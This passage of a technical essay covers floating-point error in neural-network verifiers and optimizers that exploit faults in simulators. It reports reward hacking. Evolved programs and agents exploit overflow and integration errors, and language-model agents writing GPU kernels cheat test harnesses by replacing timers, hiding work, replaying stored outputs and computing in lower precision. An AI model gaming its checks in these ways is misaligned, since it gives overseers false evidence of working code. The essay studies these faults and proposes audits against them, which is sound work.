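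The comparison is somewhat unfair to ERAN, because its single-precision mode also does the analysis in single precision. Murray therefore also tested ERAN with the analysis in double precision. ERAN then lost few of its proofs on MNIST but still lost most of them on three of the other networks.

The new term removes more than half of the proofs on CIFAR-10 because the images are numerically much larger relative to the distance ε, which makes E large compared with L × ε. The network's size does not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same design and loses less than one point.

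The method rejected every known violation and certified nothing on the networks with added constants. It also certified nothing in 16-bit precision. Its proofs assume that the processor rounds each operation separately and to nearest, which excludes fused operations and many specialized kernels. TensorFlow's single-precision code rounds the smallest numbers to zero, so Murray ran the networks with his own step-by-step program. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the certifier is a Python program without one.

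### Modelling the deployed arithmetic

A verifier can also analyse the exact operations that the deployed network performs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that standard exchange formats for networks leave out details such as the order of additions. A few researchers therefore write the network as a C program and apply general software verifiers to it. This accounts for both rounding and order, but it is slow. The largest network in that paper's benchmark has 170,000 parameters, fewer than Murray's smallest network, and Murray reports that the verifiers solve few of the benchmark's problems.

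The result also applies only to the program the verifier analysed. Zombori and colleagues note that parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. A proof would have to cover every possible order, and they point out that the number of orders grows exponentially.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that exact verification needs only a polynomial amount of memory if the floating-point format has a fixed number of exponent bits, as the standard formats do. This limit on memory still allows the running time to grow exponentially. Whether the limit holds for floating-point formats in general is an open question.

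Jia and Rinard suggest designing the network so that rounding errors cannot affect its results. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the implementation's error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact result on any machine. The designer must restrict weights and intermediate values to coarse steps, and needs a reliable bound on the error to choose those steps. They noted that robust training of such networks had been studied relatively little.

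Few verifier developers have adopted any of these remedies. Murray lists seven well-known verifiers, including Marabou and the current version of CROWN, that still assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. Some of them handle much larger networks than the methods that account for rounding. Jia and Rinard ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. Proofs about controllers in simulators also need such a statement.

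## Policy optimizers that find numerical faults in simulators

A policy is the rule an agent follows to choose its actions. A policy optimizer keeps changing that rule to raise the agent's score, and in simulation it has only the score that the simulator computes:

computed score = true score + error

A behaviour's true score is what it would earn in the system that the simulator represents. If a behaviour produces a large positive error in the computed score, the optimizer favours it as it would a real improvement. Evolutionary methods copy and vary the policies with the highest computed scores. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when high computed scores follow it. Both methods increase the error, without measuring it, whenever that is an easy way to raise the computed score.

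### A step that moves twice its length

Suppose a simulator stores an agent's position in single precision and adds each step the agent requests. The score is the distance travelled divided by effort, where effort is the total length of the requested steps. In exact arithmetic, every policy that moves forward scores exactly 1.

Just above 16,777,216, or 2²⁴, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 2 apart. If an agent at 16,777,216 takes a step of 1, it lands halfway between two of these numbers, and rounding ties to even puts it back where it started. A step of 1.0000001 lands just past the halfway point, so the agent moves 2.

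| Requested step | Actual movement | Distance per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0000001 | 2 | almost 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 1.14 |

For step lengths between 1 and 3, rounding alone makes shorter steps score higher, so an optimizer that starts at 2.5 can improve gradually until it is just above 1.

Random testing could easily miss the fault. If an agent draws its steps uniformly at random between 0 and 4, a quarter of them move it 0, half move it 2 and a quarter move it 4. The positive and negative errors cancel, so the average movement is 2, the same as the average requested step. A tester who compared total distance with total effort would find nothing wrong. An optimizer keeps only the steps with positive errors, so its errors accumulate.

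Some simulators supply a gradient by differentiating their own code. The derivative formulas treat addition as exact but use the rounded distance. For a step s and a computed distance d, the computed gradient of d/s is (s − d)/s². At s = 1.5 and d = 2 this is −0.22, so the optimizer shortens the step. In exact arithmetic, d equals s and the gradient is zero. From a step between 2 and 3, the optimizer lengthens the step instead, so it reaches the best step only from some starting points.

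Positions this large are unusual but possible. If a simulator measures position in metres from the centre of the Earth, adjacent single-precision values near 6.4 million are half a metre apart. An agent climbing at 10 metres per second, with 100 updates per second, should rise 0.1 metres per update, but rounding removes each step and the agent never rises.

Most simulated robots stay close to the origin, where a policy can gain much less from rounding error. At 10 metres, adjacent single-precision numbers are about a micrometre apart, so rounding can add at most half a micrometre to a step, or 0.05% of a one-millimetre step.

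### Overflow in an aircraft-braking simulator

The best-known case of an optimizer exploiting floating-point arithmetic comes from Robert Feldt, who evolved programs to stop aircraft on a runway. An arriving aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program sets the brake pressure on the drums. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) reports that nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs made the braking force so large that its calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, so the programs got perfect scores for landings that would have been disastrous.

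Feldt is a co-author of that account, but his original papers don't seem to mention the overflow. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the experiment. The simulator advanced in steps of 62.5 milliseconds. Each run evolved 1,000 programs for 200 generations and scored each program on 25 landings, for a total of about five million simulated landings per run. Programs received penalties for overrunning the tape, for decelerating the pilot at more than 2.8 g, and for putting too much force on the cable or the aircraft's hook.

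He did 80 such runs and tested the best program from each on 10,000 landings. On average these programs failed 13% of the tests, and the best failed 392. These failures suggest that he had already repaired the overflow. The paper does warn that errors in the evaluation environment, which it calls "a single point of failure", would affect every evolved program.

The mechanism is uncertain too. Lehman and colleagues write that numbers too large to store "roll over" to zero, but floating-point overflow gives infinity under the default rounding. An integer variable could have rolled over, or infinity could have led to NaN. A test such as "is the force above 360 kilonewtons?" is false for NaN, so the program would not be penalized. The simulator had been ported from C to Java, and the two languages convert some very large numbers differently.

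A follow-up paper, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), analysed 400 evolved programs. None exceeded the cable limit of 360 kilonewtons, and Feldt suggested that a weaker cable might be enough. A faulty force calculation could produce the same result, but a hand calculation supports his reading. The most energetic aircraft carries 88.1 million joules, and stopping it within the available 335 metres takes an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons. The two tapes share this force, so each stays well below the limit.

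### Energy from time steps and contacts

The other simulator faults that Lehman and colleagues describe have different causes. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and movements of virtual creatures made of blocks. Some of his swimming creatures reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. His simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that speed and force stay constant during each time step, and the resulting errors grew as motion got faster.

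A weight on a spring shows why fast motion pays. If the simulator updates position and speed together by Euler's method, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (2π × frequency × time step)²

No motor supplies this extra energy. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, it builds up as follows:

| Oscillations per second | Energy gain per step | Energy after one second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39% | 1.5 times the original |
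| 2 | 1.6% | 4.8 times |
| 5 | 9.9% | about 12,000 times |

Even at one oscillation per second, the gain per step is tens of thousands of times larger than a single-precision rounding error. A shadow run at higher precision would show almost the same growth, because it uses the same time step.

Sims's jumping creatures used a separate fault in the collision code. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air.

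Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots of only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those cells out, and the energy from these pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor.

A rough calculation shows how much energy such a push can supply. Suppose the ground acts like a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, and a 0.1-kilogram cell hits it at 1 metre per second. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the cell can sink a centimetre into the ground before the simulator applies any force. The spring then holds 0.5 joules, ten times the cell's kinetic energy. With a time step of 0.001 seconds, it holds at most 0.005 joules. Cheney's group fixed the simulator by adding damping at the ground, setting a minimum robot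 size and changing the time-step calculation.

| Case | What raised the score | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft braking | enormous force recorded as zero | overflow |
| Swimming creatures | fast twitching | time-step integration |
| Jumping creatures | knocking two body parts together | contact handling |
| Soft robots | sinking into the ground | time step and contact handling |
| Robots in the video game NERO | a wiggle that let them walk up walls | bug in the game engine |
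| Low-energy carbon structures | placing all atoms at one point | gap in the energy model |

None of these faults is a rounding error. In another case, an agent playing the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that earned almost unlimited points. The on-screen counter, which goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times, but the points came from a bug in the game's logic, not from the overflow.

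The collection can't show how common each type is, because Lehman and colleagues chose its 32 stories from 90 submissions, partly for their entertainment value. An agent that gains 0.05% from rounding is less fun to describe than a creature that flies through the air, and it might never be noticed at all.

### GPU kernels and loose tolerances

In 2026, measured evidence came from language models that write GPU kernels, the functions that run on a graphics processor. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a program written in the machine-learning library PyTorch, and the model must write a faster kernel that computes the same thing. A test harness compares the outputs on sampled inputs and measures the running time. Like a simulator, the harness computes the score that the model optimizes.

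KernelBench accepts an output x in place of the correct value y if

|x − y| ≤ t + t × |y|

where t is 0.0001 for single precision and 0.01 for 16-bit formats. For small outputs, the first t allows an enormous relative error:

| Correct value | Largest allowed error at t = 0.01 | As a share of the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 101% |
| 0.0000025 | 0.01 | 400,000% |

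The last row is a real case from *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026). One KernelBench problem applies softmax to lists of 393,216 numbers. Softmax turns each list into probabilities that sum to 1, so each correct output is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Two generated kernels passed the check without doing the calculation. A kernel that returned only zeros would also pass, even with the single-precision tolerance.

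The model wrote these two kernels without any training against the benchmark, so they did not come from an optimizer. But the paper points out that the benchmark's graded structure makes it attractive as a reward for reinforcement learning, which would then reinforce such kernels.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) measured the problem with agents that were trying to make kernels faster. Its runtime checks and a language-model review rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

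| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision than required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work where the timer does not look | 100 | 2.5% |
| Replaying stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Others | 29 | 0.7% |

In the most common exploit, the agents computed in a lower precision, such as half precision, and converted the result back to single precision to pass the check. One half-precision operation can have a relative error of 0.05%, about 8,000 times the single-precision limit. This is the clearest evidence that score-seeking agents produce extra rounding error, but the error was a side effect of using half precision for its speed. The error itself did not raise their scores, whereas in the step-size example the agent benefits directly from the error.

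With both the soft robots and the kernel-writing agents, the optimizer controlled a choice that also determined how accurate the calculation was. A simulator designer can prevent this by setting the precision and time step independently of the agent's design.

More than half of the rejected submissions used tricks unrelated to numerical accuracy, and other studies describe similar ones. *LARK* (2026) cites kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times by exploiting the harness. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), which used reinforcement learning, identified six types of cheating, including calling the original PyTorch operator and copying its output through a kernel that does nothing else.

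Better tests remove much of the problem. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests with four kinds of input and let the PyTorch baseline use TF32, a reduced-precision format for fast matrix multiplication, so a kernel can't beat the baseline just by switching to that format. Of the 453 kernels from five models that still passed and beat the baseline, an audit confirmed six (1.3%) as cheats. Two language models did the first review by reading the code, so the audit could have missed faults that only a numerical test would reveal.

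*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that tolerances are typically 10 to 1,000 times looser than a kernel's actual error. The study ran 24 kernels on randomly varied inputs and compared the outputs with a double-precision reference. This caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. The sample is too small to establish a high detection rate, because a test that catches only 72% of faulty kernels would catch all nine about one time in twenty. The method uses only an absolute tolerance, so someone still has to choose one that suits the size of the outputs.

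Proofs are another option, provided they model the right arithmetic. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) found faulty kernels that pass both ordinary tests and proofs over real numbers or integers, much like the neural networks in the previous section. *LARK* sets the theorem before anyone sees the kernel and uses the proof checker Lean to verify each proof. An agent's mistake can make a proof fail but can't produce a certificate for a different theorem.

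### The two searches side by side

An error search and a policy optimizer both run a program many times and concentrate on whatever has scored highest so far.

| | Error search | Policy optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | the program's inputs | the policy, and through it the states that the simulator computes |
| What it maximizes | measured error, or a quantity that predicts it | the computed score |
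| Number of trials | 200 runs per function for LSGA, about 500,000 for ATOMU | about five million landings in one run of the aircraft experiment |
| Guidance | errors, condition numbers or distances from earlier runs | scores from earlier runs, sometimes with gradients |
| Reference result | usually a higher-precision calculation | none |
| Who checks the result | the tester, with an independent reference | often nobody, until someone watches the behaviour |

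The last two rows matter most for safety. A false alarm in an error search's list of suspected faults wastes some of a developer's time. A policy optimizer outputs a policy, with nothing to show which part of the score comes from a fault.

Two findings from error search also apply to policy optimization. First, guided search can find much larger errors than random sampling even when there are very many inputs, as S3FP did on a matrix with 1.44 million entries. A policy's large number of parameters therefore doesn't protect the simulator from exploitation. Second, a weak search can miss large errors, so a longer training run or a better optimizer might exploit a simulator that a small run never did.

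Cheating by kernel-writing agents is also concentrated, and this kind of concentration makes guided search effective. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that once an agent has cheated in one attempt, its later attempts tend to reuse the same trick.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A policy optimizer favours numerical errors only when they raise the score. Ordinary rounding errors are too small to matter next to real improvements. For example, if a million policies are equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one millionth of the score, error accounts for only about five millionths of the best-looking policy's score. An optimizer gains much from error only if some behaviours cause errors far outside the usual range.

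The policy must also be able to reach the fault. An error search can set a position to 16,777,216 directly, but an agent that starts at zero and moves 1 per step needs 16.8 million steps to get there. If episodes last 1,000 steps, it never encounters the fault. But a policy can easily produce an enormous output if its formula allows one. Lehman and colleagues describe a program for a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. It used an exponential function to choose its moves and won by playing so far away that its opponents ran out of memory.

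Most policies cannot find very narrow faults. Reinforcement learning usually adds random noise to the actions, so an error that occurs at only a few exact values barely changes the average score. For example, the earlier program that computes x² − 2 has a significant error only within 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ of √2. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to x, even a policy that outputs exactly √2 lands in this region only about once in 1.6 trillion steps.

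The step-size fault can still be exploited under the same noise because it covers a wide range of steps. The best average step rises from just above 1 to about 1.18, so most noisy steps still exceed 1. The agent then travels 63% farther per unit of effort than exact arithmetic allows, compared with almost 100% farther without noise. Policy optimizers should therefore tend to exploit wide faults such as overflow and time-step errors, whereas many error searches target narrow cancellations.

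A policy can exploit small errors that accumulate over many steps. Most error searches test a single call of a function and ignore relative errors below 0.1%, but a simulator calls its functions at every step. If each step increases an agent's energy by one part in 100,000, the error in any single step is far below that threshold. After 100,000 steps, or 17 minutes at 100 steps per second, the energy has grown to 2.7 times its original value. A search over single calls would miss this fault even if it tested the right inputs.

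Discretization error is often much larger than rounding error. For Euler's method with time step h, the discretization error after one second is very roughly h. The simulator takes 1/h steps, so single-precision rounding can contribute up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸/h. At h = 0.01, the discretization error is roughly 1% and the rounding error is at most about 0.0006%. The two become equal only at about 4,000 steps per second. More accurate integration methods make rounding error relatively more important, but for a typical simulator with a coarse time step, a search for rounding error alone would miss the larger source of error.

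### Auditing a simulator by error search

A developer can adapt error search to simulators by comparing whole trajectories instead of single function calls. The objective becomes

score gap = score in normal precision − score in higher precision

The sign is important because a policy optimizer will exploit only the positive gaps. The audit could run as follows:

1. Choose a starting state and a policy, and run an episode in normal precision.
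2. Run the same episode again in higher precision, and compute the score gap.
3. Vary the starting state and the policy's parameters with a guided method such as BGRT or a genetic algorithm, and keep those that increase the gap.
4. Repeat the worst episodes with a smaller time step, and watch recordings of them.

How step 2 is done affects how to interpret the gap. Chiang and colleagues gave their programs only single-precision inputs so that the normal and high-precision versions started from identical numbers. A simulator audit needs the same precaution for starting states, physical constants and the policy's parameters. Chiang and colleagues also checked that the order in which parallel threads ran could not affect their results. Without such a check, ordinary variation between runs can look like a precision fault.

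In their test of LU decomposition, the two precisions can order the rows of a matrix differently, and both orders can be valid. They therefore multiplied the factors back together before comparing the results. Similarly, a simulated walking robot might lead with a different foot in each run, so comparing the scores makes more sense than comparing the position of every joint.

The second run should be independent, because standard shadow execution would also miss any collision that rounding made the normal run miss. An independent run can detect the collision and produce a different score.

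The developer should also decide whether to replay the recorded actions or let the policy respond to the new states. Replaying them isolates the effect of the simulator's arithmetic. Letting the policy respond shows whether it keeps its advantage at higher precision, which is closer to what a user wants to know.

Higher precision reveals only some faults, so the audit needs other comparisons as well:

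| Change | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Higher precision with a wider exponent range | rounding and floating-point overflow |
| Smaller time step | integration errors, and contacts that depend on the time step |
| Comparing energy gained with the work done by motors and outside forces | free energy from any cause |

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* describes a check similar to the energy comparison, a detector that flags any kernel whose running time is more than 10% below the minimum that the hardware physically allows. Both checks work without knowledge of how the agent cheated. The energy comparison would have exposed the twitching swimmers and the vibrating robots, but it would have missed the aircraft programs if the energy calculation also used a force of zero.

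The audit could also test whether training exploits numerical error. The developer saves the policy at regular intervals during training and measures the average score gap of each saved version. If the gap grows along with the score, part of the apparent improvement comes from numerical error. Repeating the measurement with a smaller time step tests whether training exploits discretization error.

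### The cost of one audit

Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and takes 0.1 seconds in normal precision, and the search tries 10,000 episodes. If the simulator uses single precision, the reference can be a version compiled for double precision. The first row below assumes that this version takes twice as long as the normal one. The other rows use the slowdowns reported earlier for shadow-execution tools, which a simulator that already uses doubles might need:

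| Method | Time per trial | One processor core | 64 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate run in double precision | 0.3 s | 50 minutes | 47 seconds |
| EFTSanitizer, 12.3 times slower | 1.2 s | 3.4 hours | 3 minutes |
| FPSanitizer, 111 times slower | 11 s | 31 hours | 29 minutes |
| Herbgrind, 574 times slower | 57 s | 6.6 days | 2.5 hours |

These figures are rough because the slowdown depends on the program and the 64-core column assumes that the work divides perfectly across cores. The computation seems feasible for a small simulator but would be much harder for one that takes an hour per episode, where 10,000 trials would need more than a year of processor time, not counting any reference runs. Adapting the code could also take longer than running it, since many simulators call libraries that support only one precision.

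### Why chaos makes score gaps hard to interpret

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially until they are as large as the motion. Contacts often amplify small differences in this way, because a tiny change in position can determine whether a foot catches on an obstacle.

Suppose the difference between two trajectories doubles every quarter of a second. A single-precision rounding error starts at about 2⁻²⁴ of the size of the motion and grows as large as the motion itself after 24 doublings, or six seconds. A double-precision error starts at about 2⁻⁵³ and takes a little over 13 seconds. By the end of a ten-second episode, the single-precision trajectory is unrelated to the accurate one, while the double-precision trajectory is still close to it. Each additional second of accuracy requires four more bits of precision.

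The two scores can then differ greatly even though every operation is as accurate as the format allows. A search that maximizes this difference tends to find the most chaotic episodes, such as one where a robot barely keeps its balance in one run and falls in the other. A policy cannot rely on such a difference, because another tiny change could reverse the outcome.

An exploitable fault raises the score consistently. To look for one, the developer can take a policy with a large gap, run it from many slightly changed starting states, and compare the average scores in the two precisions. These must not be starting states the search used, because the search selected those for their large gaps. If scores vary between starting states with a standard deviation of 20, an average gap of 5 is twice its standard error after about 128 runs in each precision. At 0.3 seconds per pair of runs, checking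 the 20 policies with the largest gaps takes about 13 minutes on one core.

Comparing the normal and high-precision runs over short intervals avoids most of the chaos. The developer can restart the high-precision run from the normal run's state every tenth of a second and sum the differences in energy or reward. The differences grow by only about a third in that time. Random rounding errors largely cancel in the sum, while a fault that repeatedly favours the agent accumulates.
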